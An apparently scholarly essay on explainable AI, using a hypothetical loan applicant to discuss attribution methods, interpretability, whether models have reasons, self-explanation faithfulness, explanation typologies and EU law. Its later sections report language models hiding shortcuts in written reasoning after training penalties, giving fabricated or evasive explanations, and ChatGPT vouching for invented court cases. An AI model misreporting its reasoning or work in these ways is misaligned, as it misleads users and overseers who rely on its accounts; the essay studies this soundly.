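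But the methods may not be independent. Suppose two tools learn from the lender's past decisions and neither tests altered forms. Since most people on Ana's street owe a lot, the tools might both give her address as the reason for her refusal. Schuster and Boge therefore also require each method first to be consistent across related cases. A tool fails this requirement if it attributes Ana's refusal to her debt but attributes the refusal of someone with almost identical figures to income.

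They accept that consistency isn't enough, since a tool that attributed every refusal to debt would be perfectly consistent. Even consistency and agreement together don't guarantee a correct explanation. Both tools could wrongly attribute every refusal on Ana's street to the applicant's address and still meet both requirements. An engineer could expose the mistake by changing the address on one form.

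Disagreement between attributions doesn't always mean that a method has failed. Ana's income contributed more to her score than her debt did when both are measured from zero, but her debt accounts for the whole difference between her score and Ben's. Both attributions are correct, and they differ because they use different baselines. The phrase "comparable contexts" in Schuster and Boge's requirement has to exclude such cases, or correct attributions would count as failures.

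### Rival explanations that fit equally well

A rule that the lender refuses everyone who earns 40 or less fits the five applicants as well as the debt rule does. It is wrong only about Ben. Ana would conclude from the debt rule that she should pay off debt and from the income rule that she should earn more, and the table gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that no single simplified explanation stays reliable when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an explanation does almost as well as the true model on the present cases, with an average extra error of at most ε, but does badly on some group, with an average extra error of at least δ. If a share λ of the present cases is replaced by cases from that group, the explanation's extra error will be at least

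λδ − ε

Suppose the debt rule is wrong about only 2% of the lender's applicants, all of them high earners with debts. Then ε is 0.02, and δ is 1 because the rule is wrong about everyone in that group. If an advertising campaign replaces 30% of the applicants with people like Fay, the formula gives an error rate of at least 28%. The actual rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 30%, or 31.4%, even though the lender's model hasn't changed.

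Li also simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula, trained five models of several kinds to predict them accurately, and explained each model with SHAP. The true average contributions were 37.5 points for recent credit inquiries and 31.25 for length of credit history. SHAP's figures ranged across the models from 35.6 to 41.8 for inquiries and from 27.7 to 35.4 for history. For two of the models, the order of the two least important features was also reversed. The disagreement is fairly mild, since all five models put inquiries first and history second. It doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about any of the models, because they could have learned slightly different things.

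Li's solution is to collect many explanations that fit about equally well, called a Rashomon set, and combine them into a final explanation. One language model writes the explanations, a second makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions until the predictions stop improving. The method predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform more accurately than the alternatives Li tried.

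Seeing both one-rule explanations would help Ana, because she would learn that income and debt may both matter. But Li measures an explanation's fidelity by how well it captures the true relationships in the data. An explanation could score higher on this measure by describing borrowers more accurately than the lender's model does, but it would then be a worse account of why the lender refused Ana.

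### How a model works and what it has learned

In 2022, Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity. We may not understand how a model works, including how training adjusts it and how it gets from an input to an output, or we may not know what it has learned from the data. Boge and Mosig illustrate the difference with networks that particle physicists trained to distinguish signals from background events. Adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved the networks' performance, but statistically removing the information in those quantities ruined it. The networks had evidently learned to use that information, but the experiments didn't show how they stored it or computed with it.

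In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses Boge's distinction to criticise existing methods. Gim argues that many of them mainly make a model's computation more visible and leave much of what it has learned unclear. To trust a model because of an explanation, in Gim's strong sense, people need access to the learned structures that produce its outputs, not just reliable predictions.

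The wolf classifier seems to be a counterexample. LIME showed that the classifier had learned to use snow but revealed almost nothing about its inner workings, so if anything LIME reduced the other kind of opacity. But a picture with everything except the snow greyed out doesn't settle what the classifier's rule is, much as the yellow shovel didn't. Rudin gives an even clearer example, in which a classifier's heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". The maps showed which part of the photograph the network relied on but not what it had detected there. Gim's criticism therefore seems fair for methods that only highlight parts of an input, though the particle physicists did learn something about what their networks had learned without examining their inner workings.

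### Do descriptions of internal mechanisms escape the problem?

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside networks, avoids the error that Rudin found in the COMPAS dispute. A surrogate only has to imitate a model's outputs, which it can do using different features, but a description of a mechanism is meant to follow the model's own steps. Schuster and Boge therefore see this research as taking the requirements of causal-mechanistic explanation seriously.

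Any description short enough to read still leaves things out, and it can be wrong in the same way as a surrogate. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small network, and an engineer reports that one unit in it computes 3 × debt. The unit does this for debts up to 30, but its output can't rise above 90. The report is therefore correct for Ana but wrong for someone who owes 40. Listing every weight would avoid the error, but the result would again be a printout that nobody can follow.

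Finding a short and accurate description may also be impractical. Oh cites proofs that searching for concise circuits inside networks is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known procedure can do it quickly in every case. These proofs concern the worst case, and researchers may still find good descriptions of particular networks. Beisbart (2026) lists the lack of informative higher-level descriptions as one of several causes of opacity in machine learning. Such descriptions would have to group many small operations under a few headings, and for each heading we would again have to ask which falsehoods are harmless.

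A description of a mechanism can be tested in a way that a surrogate can't. If the engineer is right about the unit for debt, setting its output to zero should raise Ana's score from 30 to 60, and anyone with access to the network can check whether it does. The debt rule can't be tested this way, because no part of it is supposed to correspond to a part of the network.

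## Does a model have reasons, and can it report them?

Switching off part of a network can show what produced Ana's score, but it won't tell her anyone's reasons for not lending to her. When people ask each other "Why did you do that?", they usually want reasons. Some philosophers think an explanation of a model can give the model's reasons, much as a loan officer can give theirs, while others think the comparison is a mistake. The dispute has become more pressing because language models write out reasons for their own answers when asked.

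### What moved the loan officer

Suppose a loan officer called Hana, rather than a model, refused Ana's application. Hana had slept badly, which made her strict with everyone that day. Her bad night is a cause of the refusal, but it isn't a reason for which she refused, since she never considered it. Her reason, which philosophers call a motivating reason, was that Ana owed too much to take on another loan. A justification is something that supports the decision regardless of who offers it, such as records showing that a third of past borrowers with Ana's figures failed to repay.

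A motivating reason may not justify the decision it led to. If Hana misread the form and refused Ana because she thought Ana owed 100, her reason doesn't support the refusal, because it's false. A reason can also justify a decision without having motivated it. If Hana refused Ana because she disliked people from Ana's street, and never looked at the debt, the repayment records still support the refusal.

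In the loan model, Ana's debt is a cause of her low score, and the repayment records might justify counting debt against her. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can also refuse someone *for* a reason, as Hana did.

### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), starts from the purpose of most XAI research, which is to help people judge whether an automated decision is justified. When a person makes the decision, we accept an explanation such as "the judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him". We don't ask for a complete account of the person's brain, which is at least as hard to follow as a deep network.

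Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physics, from its design, or from the assumption that it is a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last the intentional stance. His favourite example was a chess computer, whose next move is very hard to predict from its circuits but much easier if we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

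According to Zerilli, an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough for judging the decision if it has roughly this form and tracks the system's behaviour. For Ana, the explanation might be that the system is trying to avoid bad loans and takes a debt of 10 to be too much for someone who earns 30 and is new to her job. This simplifies the formula, but it correctly predicts what happens to people with similar figures, and Ana can argue with it. Zerilli accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

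Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view by asking who is to blame when a system gets something wrong. In their example, an automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last and excludes her, perhaps because of her race and gender. People could rightly blame Herbert, the human resources manager, if he had done this himself, but when the system does it, there may be nobody to blame. They therefore want a person like Herbert to make the final decision. But people are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are doing, so Herbert needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues think reasons are especially suitable as explanations here, and argue this from a case in which the person and the system disagree.

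The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose Ana applies again with an income of 35. She now scores 40, so her application goes to a reviewer, and the system recommends refusing it. The reviewer knows that Ana's parents have agreed to pay off her debt. That is a reason to set the recommendation aside if it rests mainly on the debt, but not if it rests mainly on her short employment.

This is a strong argument for giving reviewers something they can weigh. But the reviewer only needs to know which of Ana's figures lowered her score and whether that figure is a good ground for refusing a loan. The first question is about a cause and the second about a justification, and the reviewer could answer both without supposing that the system had a motivating reason. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly argues that XAI can provide publicly available reasons that justify an opaque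 system's outputs, even if some uncertainty remains about what caused them. Peters adds that conclusions in science done entirely by humans are never certain either.

### Graff's argument against reasons

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) divides theories of reason explanations into two families and argues that neither fits explainable AI. Graff names Zerilli and Baum et al. as opponents.

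On causal or dispositional theories, we explain an action by citing states of the agent that caused it or disposed the agent to do it. But not every such state is a reason. Hana's belief about the debt was her reason partly because she took the debt to count against lending. Graff doesn't see how the causal states of a black-box model could give rise to an attitude like that. One could compare the loan formula to kitchen scales, which respond to the weight of a bag of flour without taking it to count against anything.

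On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows what was good about a decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the decision right. Hana could say that debt matters because people with large debts often fail to repay, and that this matters because the lender would lose money. The formula takes three points off for each thousand of debt because that weight fitted the lender's past loans. That is a fact about training, not the formula's own reason for the weight. The lender's managers may have good reasons for using the formula, but those reasons are theirs. Graff argues that interpretative theories apply only to decision-makers with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that black-box models don't meet this condition.

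Graff concludes that we should think of XAI's outputs as causal or other kinds of explanation rather than as reasons. Calling them reasons could lead people to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

Zerilli has a partial reply. The intentional stance only requires us to treat the system *as if* it had beliefs, and an as-if description might be enough for judging a decision. Zerilli can then keep the practical proposal, but not the claim that the description states the model's own reasons.

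*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the comparison with human decisions, denying that people's decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems. One difference is that giving a reason can affect what a person does next. After telling Ana that her debt was the problem, Hana would be under some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar figures the same way, and Ana could complain if Hana didn't. An XAI tool's explanation has no such effect on the model, which goes on behaving as it did before even if the explanation is wrong.

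### Could an AI system be an agent?

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) also builds on Dennett but comes close to the opposite conclusion. It sets three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have different courses of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires must be what makes the difference to its actions. Someone signing a contract in normal circumstances meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker doesn't.

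List doesn't require an agent to break the laws of nature or to be unpredictable. To find out whether a system meets the conditions, we should ask whether we have good explanatory grounds for saying it does. Being made of simple mechanical parts doesn't count against a system, since people are made of cells that don't think either. List doesn't try to settle whether any current AI system meets the conditions.

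List and Graff could agree about the loan model. Its formula already predicts every score exactly, so saying that the model wants to avoid bad loans would add nothing. Graff is also writing about explanations of a model's classifications, while List's conditions are easier to apply to a system that pursues a goal over many steps.

They disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and concerns. An AI system that books business travel might choose a slow train because the fast one costs more, then switch to the fast one when it learns that a client is paying. If the best explanation of this behaviour is that the system wants to keep its employer's costs down, List would accept that as good evidence that it does. Graff could reply that the system may still not regard saving money as worth doing. That reply is convincing for the loan formula, but less so here. It's hard to say what further behaviour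 would prove that the system cares about costs, and Hana's colleagues also judge what she cares about from what she says and does.

### Asking the model itself

Hana can tell Ana why she refused her application. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each form and decides. The model refuses Ana, and when she asks why, it gives a self-explanation, saying that her debt is too high for her income.

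Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such statements don't explain the output. A language model generates both its answer and its explanation by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer. If the model can't access these while generating the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for both in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar concludes that self-explanations are "outputs like any other" and calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

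Sarkar illustrates the danger with lawyers in New York who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. ChatGPT replied that they were and named legal databases where it said they could be found.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a guessing game to make a similar point. A user asks a language model to think of a number, asks it several questions about the number, and finally asks what it was. The model answers "7", but it may not have chosen a number before that last question. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each word the model chooses. Suppose an experimenter repeats the game with the same questions, keeping the temperature at zero until the last question and then raising it. Every game is identical up to that point, so if the model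 says 7 in one game and 4 in another, the two answers can't both be reports of a number it had already chosen.

Ana's case is a little different because the model did refuse her, and its explanation can be right or wrong about why. Sarkar argues that the model doesn't write its explanation by inspecting how it reached its answer, but the explanation could still be true. A clerk who has never seen Ana's file could correctly guess that debt was the problem. The model may be more likely than the clerk to be right, because the same parameters produce both the decision and the explanation. If training has made its decisions sensitive to debt, it may also have made its explanations likely to mention debt.

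### What does "Why did you say that?" ask for?

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the standard Sarkar uses. Choi argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of internal activity. A language model can supply such reasons. Choi adds that people, too, explain their remarks without reporting what their neurons did.

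This is right about many questions. If a language model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a user asks why, the user probably wants evidence about Canberra. Sarkar largely agrees. When an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, Sarkar thinks users need to know what the formula does far more than how the model came up with it. Sarkar also thinks self-explanations can help people justify and evaluate an output.

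But Choi's contrast between reasons and internal activity omits that people who give a reason for a decision are also making a claim about what led to it. Hana isn't describing her neurons when she says "because of the debt", but her claim is false if she really refused because of Ana's street, even if the debt would have been a good reason to refuse. Ana's question to the language model is also about what the decision depended on, and a sensible argument against lending to her might not answer it.

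Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. In medicine, a language model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong if the explanation is meant only as an argument. A doctor who can check the evidence can act on it whether or not it produced the model's answer. But if Ana wants to know what to change before she applies again, she needs an explanation of what actually produced the model's answer.

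### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers often test self-explanations in the way that CHIVE tests explanations, by whether they help someone predict the model's answers to slightly different questions.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without seeing the model's explanation and then after reading it. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

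The gain in accuracy was small partly because of the questions. When a question was altered only slightly, many people simply assumed, correctly, that the model would give the same answer. When the alteration introduced a new condition, the explanation often didn't cover it. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that people could apply to the new question.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test, with language models instead of people making the predictions. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. For example, a model might have to say whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models then predicted the first model's judgement on another case, usually a real record that differed in at most two features. If A is the predictors'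 accuracy without the explanation and B is their accuracy with it, the score is

(B − A) / (1 − A)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 9/30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument, that a self-explanation can carry no special information about the model. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the average score was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so the other model's explanations provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the useful information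 seems to be what any capable model would give as reasons for the answer.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. But it might also come from the shared parameters, without the model examining its own decision. Similarly, two loan officers who trained at the same branch might explain each other's decisions better than an outsider could because they learned to worry about the same things.

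Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it evidently wasn't following that principle, even though the principle might have justified its original choice.

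Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests of this kind count other quirks of language models as unfaithfulness. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a trivial change such as a missing comma can change its answer. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of random variation for two of their models. For one, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

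Results from language-model predictors may not apply to people. Hong and Roth also used language models as judges, and explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The explanations may contain information that people fail to use.

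Most uses of language models involve longer answers than yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news stories and give medical suggestions, with explanations. They split each explanation into separate points and checked how many of the points that should have carried over appeared in the model's response to a new but related input. For news summaries, 81% to 89% did, depending on how the researchers asked for the explanation, but for medical suggestions only 51% to 59% did. The medical figures are less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo did the splitting and got it right for only 57% of the medical explanations. Medical advice can also change sharply with one new fact, such as when someone with chest pain during exercise mentions a new high-caffeine supplement.

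### Can a model say what would change its answer?

Ana could ask the language model a more precise question: what income would have got her the loan? The answer is a counterfactual, which anyone can check by submitting the form again with that income.

Mayne and colleagues' earlier paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), tested seven language models in this way on three sets of simple records. The researchers first collected a model's prediction for every record in a set, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to alter a record so that its prediction would change.

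Without further instructions, the models almost always produced a change that worked but was often far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. If the language model's real threshold for Ana were an income of 40, the first kind of answer would be like telling her to earn 100, which would work but is nearly useless as advice. The second would be like telling her to earn 32, which could lead to another refusal. Telling the models to predict their own behaviour while they worked out the answer did not significantly help.

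This fits the modest scores in the prediction tests. A model can often name a factor that matters to its decision without being able to predict how much that factor would have to change to reverse the decision. Ana would do better to have the lender run her form with a range of incomes than to ask the model.

### When the model leaves something out

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may contain the real causes of the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) finds that models tend not to disclose its influence when asked to explain their answers. The researchers insert a thought into the reasoning, such as a health concern that leads the model to leave Coca-Cola out of an answer where it would normally appear, and then ask the model to explain the omission. An explanation counts as disclosure if it cites the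 inserted thought, as fabricated if it gives a specific but false cause, and as evasive if it gives no real cause.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

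### Which of the three can a self-explanation be?

The language model's statement that Ana's debt is too high for her income can be a justification. To judge whether it is a good one, a regulator would look at repayment records and would not need to know anything about the model. The justification would be just as good or bad if Hana had written it.

The statement can also correctly report a cause, but Ana can't tell this from the statement alone, however sensible it sounds. Someone has to change the debt on her form and see whether the model's output changes. The prediction tests suggest that such reports are a useful place to start looking, but are wrong too often to replace this check.

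Whether the statement can report the model's own reason depends on whether the model has reasons. If Graff's argument applies to language models, they have no reasons to report. If a language model meets List's conditions, the statement could give its reason, but only if the model's view of Ana's debt made the difference to its decision. To check this, the lender would have to run much the same tests as for a cause. If the lender resubmits her form with no debt and the model still refuses her, the debt probably isn't why the model turned her down, though it may be a fair argument against the loan.

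## What typologies of explanation exist for designers?

Suppose a designer at the lender is drafting the refusal letters, and Ana's reads "You were refused because your debt is 10". This is true, since she would have got the loan with a debt of 3. But the designer still has to decide what else the letter should contain, and whether the lender's staff or a regulator need something different. A typology can serve as a checklist of the kinds of explanation, which makes it easier to spot any that are missing.

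Designers can choose from many typologies. Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* describes a trend of producing new ones, which has led to several competing ways of constructing them. Typologies commonly sort methods by technical traits, such as whether a method is post-hoc, whether it works on any kind of model, and whether it explains one output or the whole model. These traits help an engineer work out which methods will run on the lender's model, but they don't help much with wording a letter. Both Zednik and Liao et al. sort explanations by the question they answer. Other typologies sort them by what they explain, what people want to change, or what duties a company has to fulfil.

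### Sorting by what needs explaining

*Quod erat demonstrandum?* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) describes an explanation as a thing to be explained (the explanandum), several things that explain it (the explanantia) and a relationship that links them. Its typology sorts explanations by the explanandum, which is most useful when explanations sound alike. For example, "The lender refused Ana because her debt is 10" explains one output, while "People with large debts often fail to repay because their instalments use up their income" explains a pattern among borrowers.

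A designer who sorted the lender's explanations this way might find that they all concerned single decisions, leaving an auditor with no explanation of the model as a whole. Sorting can also show that an explanation doesn't answer the question asked, as when Ana asks why she was refused and the lender replies with a fact about borrowers in general.

The draft letter explains a single output. "You were refused because your income is 30" would also count as an explanation of a single output. So would "You were refused because of your street", even though the model never uses addresses. To tell these explanations apart, a designer has to look beyond the explanandum, the thing being explained. Cabitza and colleagues also sort explanations by how the explanantia, the things that do the explaining, are presented and by how they relate to the explanandum.

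Presentation is easier to specify than the relationship. The lender could tell Ana about her debt in a sentence or show it as a bar of −30 on a chart. The draft letter expresses the relationship with only the word "because". By that, the designer might mean that the debt took 30 points off her score (a contribution), that she would have got the loan with a debt of 3 (a counterfactual), or that a large debt is a good reason to refuse someone (a justification). Ana would need different evidence to dispute each of these. The plural "explanantia" also matters here, because her refusal followed from her income, her debt, her short employment and the lender's cut-off, and the letter mentions only one of them.

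Cabitza and colleagues hope that definitions like theirs will lead to clear inventories of explanations, clear criteria for verifying them and clear methods for validating them. They divide possible quality criteria into epistemological and psychological ones.

### Sorting by what people want to change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, thinks that people ask for explanations because they want to know where to intervene. Someone who wants a different output needs a different kind of explanation from someone who wants people to understand the output, or who doubts that a model should be making the decision at all. Yao distinguishes four kinds:

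| Kind | Purpose | Methods Yao lists | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | To find what in the model led to a particular output | Heatmaps, LIME, Shapley values | Debt took 30 points off Ana's score |
| Expectation | To know how the model behaves in general | Interpretable architectures, guarantees against adversarial attacks, checks for biased patterns | More debt never raises anyone's score |
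| Explication | To help a particular person understand | Better interfaces, Google's What-If tool, a scale for rating how understandable explanations are | "With a debt of 3 you would have got the loan" |
| Role | To justify using the model in its social setting | Human review, plans for regaining control, regulation | The formula decides clear cases and a person decides borderline ones |

Yao derives these kinds by combining David Marr's levels for studying an information-processing system, which Zednik also used, with Hempel's distinction between explaining particular facts and explaining general regularities. Yao adds a fourth level to Marr's three, the social role that people give to the system. Diagnostic explanations describe the model's mechanism for one output, while expectation explanations describe it in general. The other two kinds are social. Explication explanations concern one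 person's understanding, and role explanations concern the model's place in society.

Where to intervene depends on the kind of explanation. An engineer can change a particular output by working on the trained model, but may have to choose a different architecture to get a guarantee about all outputs. A designer improves understanding by changing how the lender presents the information, and the lender's managers might add human reviewers or new procedures to make the model fit its role. Many needs require more than one kind of explanation. Yao recommends diagnostic and role explanations if the lender wants to trace errors and find out who was responsible for them. If it wants users to trust the system only as much as they should, it needs explication and expectation explanations.

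None of the four kinds of explanation can replace the others. If someone prescribes the wrong drug, learning that they are a qualified doctor shows that they were allowed to write prescriptions, but not what went wrong this time. But the kinds do depend on each other. An explication that Ana finds clear is no good if it doesn't match what the model did, so someone has to check it with diagnostic methods.

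Yao compares tools such as LIME to an aeroplane's flight recorder. After a crash, investigators use the recorder to learn what state the plane was in, but they also look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and recommend changes to prevent another accident. Yao would therefore call these tools "AI Model Diagnostics" rather than explanations, so that people don't give them too much authority.

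The sentence in Ana's letter belongs to two of Yao's kinds. It is diagnostic because it makes a claim about what lowered her score, which an engineer can check by changing the debt on her form. It is also an explication, since it was written for Ana, and the designer can check whether it works by asking her what she would do next. Classifying it both ways is helpful because it could pass one check and fail the other. The letter contains no expectation explanation, so Ana can't tell whether the lender treats other people's debts the same way. It also lacks a role explanation, so she can't tell why a formula decided her application without anyone reading it.

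Some entries in Yao's scheme are odd. A human reviewer may be a good safeguard, but having one doesn't explain Ana's refusal, and a rating scale measures explanations but isn't one. Yao can include them because the scheme sorts methods by the interventions they serve, but as a result it covers much of what makes a system acceptable as well as what explains it. Counting LIME among the methods that reveal a mechanism is also generous, because LIME works only from inputs and outputs. It couldn't distinguish the two programs that checked a job contract and an applicant's ethnicity in opposite orders.

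### What European law requires

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the rules a company must follow. In the European Union, these rules have become more definite since scholars began debating whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right to an explanation.

In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as too low. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Under the judgment, as quoted by the website datenschutz notizen, people can ask for "the procedure and principles actually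 applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm itself, and closed proceedings are possible where trade secrets are at issue.

The words "actually applied" seem to require some faithfulness to the model. A lender could hardly satisfy them by citing a debt-to-income ratio that its model never computes. If Ana's lender is in the EU, its draft letter probably falls short too, because it gives one figure and no procedure. Without publishing the weights, the lender could add that it awards points for income and long employment, subtracts points for debt, and refuses anyone whose total is too low.

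Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. As Tsakalakis and colleagues describe it, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similar effects and certain adverse effects on a person. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act classes most systems for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems that assign people to schools. The right might matter to applicants who score between 40 and 49, because a person decides their cases and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Under a newer EU directive on consumer credit, borrowers can also request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated credit assessment. National laws that implement the directive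 were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

None of these rules includes a template letter. Leue and colleagues cite Walke and others, whose analysis found the AI Act's rules so abstract that specific measures of explainability were hard to derive from them. Somebody therefore has to turn "meaningful information about the logic involved" into an instruction that a programmer can follow, such as "tell applicants whether a given piece of data contributed to the decision". Tsakalakis and colleagues give this job to a "legal engineer", who has legal training and enough technical knowledge to work with both the compliance team and the engineers.

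### Nine dimensions

To build their typology, Tsakalakis and colleagues followed a standard procedure from information systems research. Working with partners in finance and education, they collected requirements from laws, official guidance and the partners' own wishes, such as reusing explanations on a large scale, producing them before anyone asked, and protecting trade secrets. They grouped these requirements into dimensions, then compared the dimensions with properties of explanations in the literature. They stopped revising when a round no longer added, merged or split any dimensions. They also wanted to stay within psychologist George Miller's limit of seven items, plus or minus two, and ended up with nine dimensions.

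The table applies the nine dimensions to the sentence in Ana's letter, assuming that EU law covers the lender.

| Dimension | Options | "You were refused because your debt is 10" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Law, official guidance or internal policy | Law and official guidance |
| Timing | Before or after the thing it explains | After |
| Autonomy | Unprompted or on request | Unprompted |
| Trigger | An action, the processing of data or a decision | A decision |
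| Content | The minimum information, how sensitive it is and who may see it | A reason and a personal figure, which Ana may see |
| Scope | Specific to one case or the same in every case | Specific to Ana |
| Goal | To help someone understand or to help them act | To justify the refusal and let her contest it |
| Recipient | Someone inside or outside the organisation | The applicant |
| Criticality | Mandatory or recommended | Mandatory |

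Tsakalakis and colleagues call the two options under scope "local" and "universal", which are easy to confuse with the usual terms "local" and "global". By their definition, a universal explanation is one that the company can send to everybody unchanged, such as the address for appeals, and it doesn't have to be about the model.

Most of the detail is in the goals dimension. Eight of the goals concern understanding. An explanation may give the reasons for an output, describe the main steps of the process, or state how well the system performs. It may also report whether the input data is accurate, how the decision will affect the person, how the organisation keeps control of the system, how it has dealt with bias, and how it has limited the data to what it needs.

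The other ten concern action. People may want to see their data, correct it, delete it, move it to another company or restrict its use. They may also want to report an error, challenge an output, ask for a human review, get more information, or change how the system behaves.

Once the designer has picked a goal, the typology becomes more demanding than it looks in the table. If Ana has to be able to contest the refusal, Tsakalakis and colleagues hold that it isn't enough for her to make sense of the letter. She must also be able to judge whether the decision was lawful. They take a list of minimum contents from guidance by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. By this standard, an automated decision should come with:

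- the information the system took into account
- the rationale for the decision
- the key points at which the decision was made
- any alternatives, and why they were not preferred
- how to ask for a review
- how to appeal, and on what grounds

The draft letter has part of the first two items and none of the others. This list reminds the designer to include the address for appeals more directly than sorting by explanandum or using Yao's four kinds would have.

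### A loan and a school place

Tsakalakis and colleagues tried the typology in pilot studies with the credit agency Experian UK and the school admissions team of Southampton City Council. They also built an "Explanation Assistant", a program that writes sentences from the records of how a decision came about. The minimum content determines which facts the program retrieves, while the recipient and the goal shape the wording. The researchers chose not to use generative AI because they wanted to avoid imprecise, probabilistic techniques.

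In the loan pilot, Alex applies through a bank's website. Like Ana's lender, the bank approves high scores, rejects low ones and sends those in between to an officer. Before Alex applies, the bank explains that the system is automated, which data it uses and why. It also offers sliders that show how a different income or repayment might change the projected interest rate. After a refusal, the bank tells Alex that the reason was a negative credit history, lists three late payments and gives an email address for requesting a review.

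The bank's staff see a fuller explanation, which includes the cut-off of 750 and Alex's score of 715. It also states that this score could have justified a loan of up to £10,000, but that the bank rejected this option because the amount differed too much from what Alex had asked for. Alex would probably have wanted to know about this option. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the samples show a tension between applicants' needs and companies' interests, and that the partners approved the samples. The dimensions for content and recipient require a designer to record who sees what, but the company still decides what to disclose to each recipient.

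They also doubt that counterfactuals help much in challenging a loan decision, since people can't alter their finances at will. That's a good reason to doubt counterfactuals as advice, but they can still alert an applicant to a typing error.

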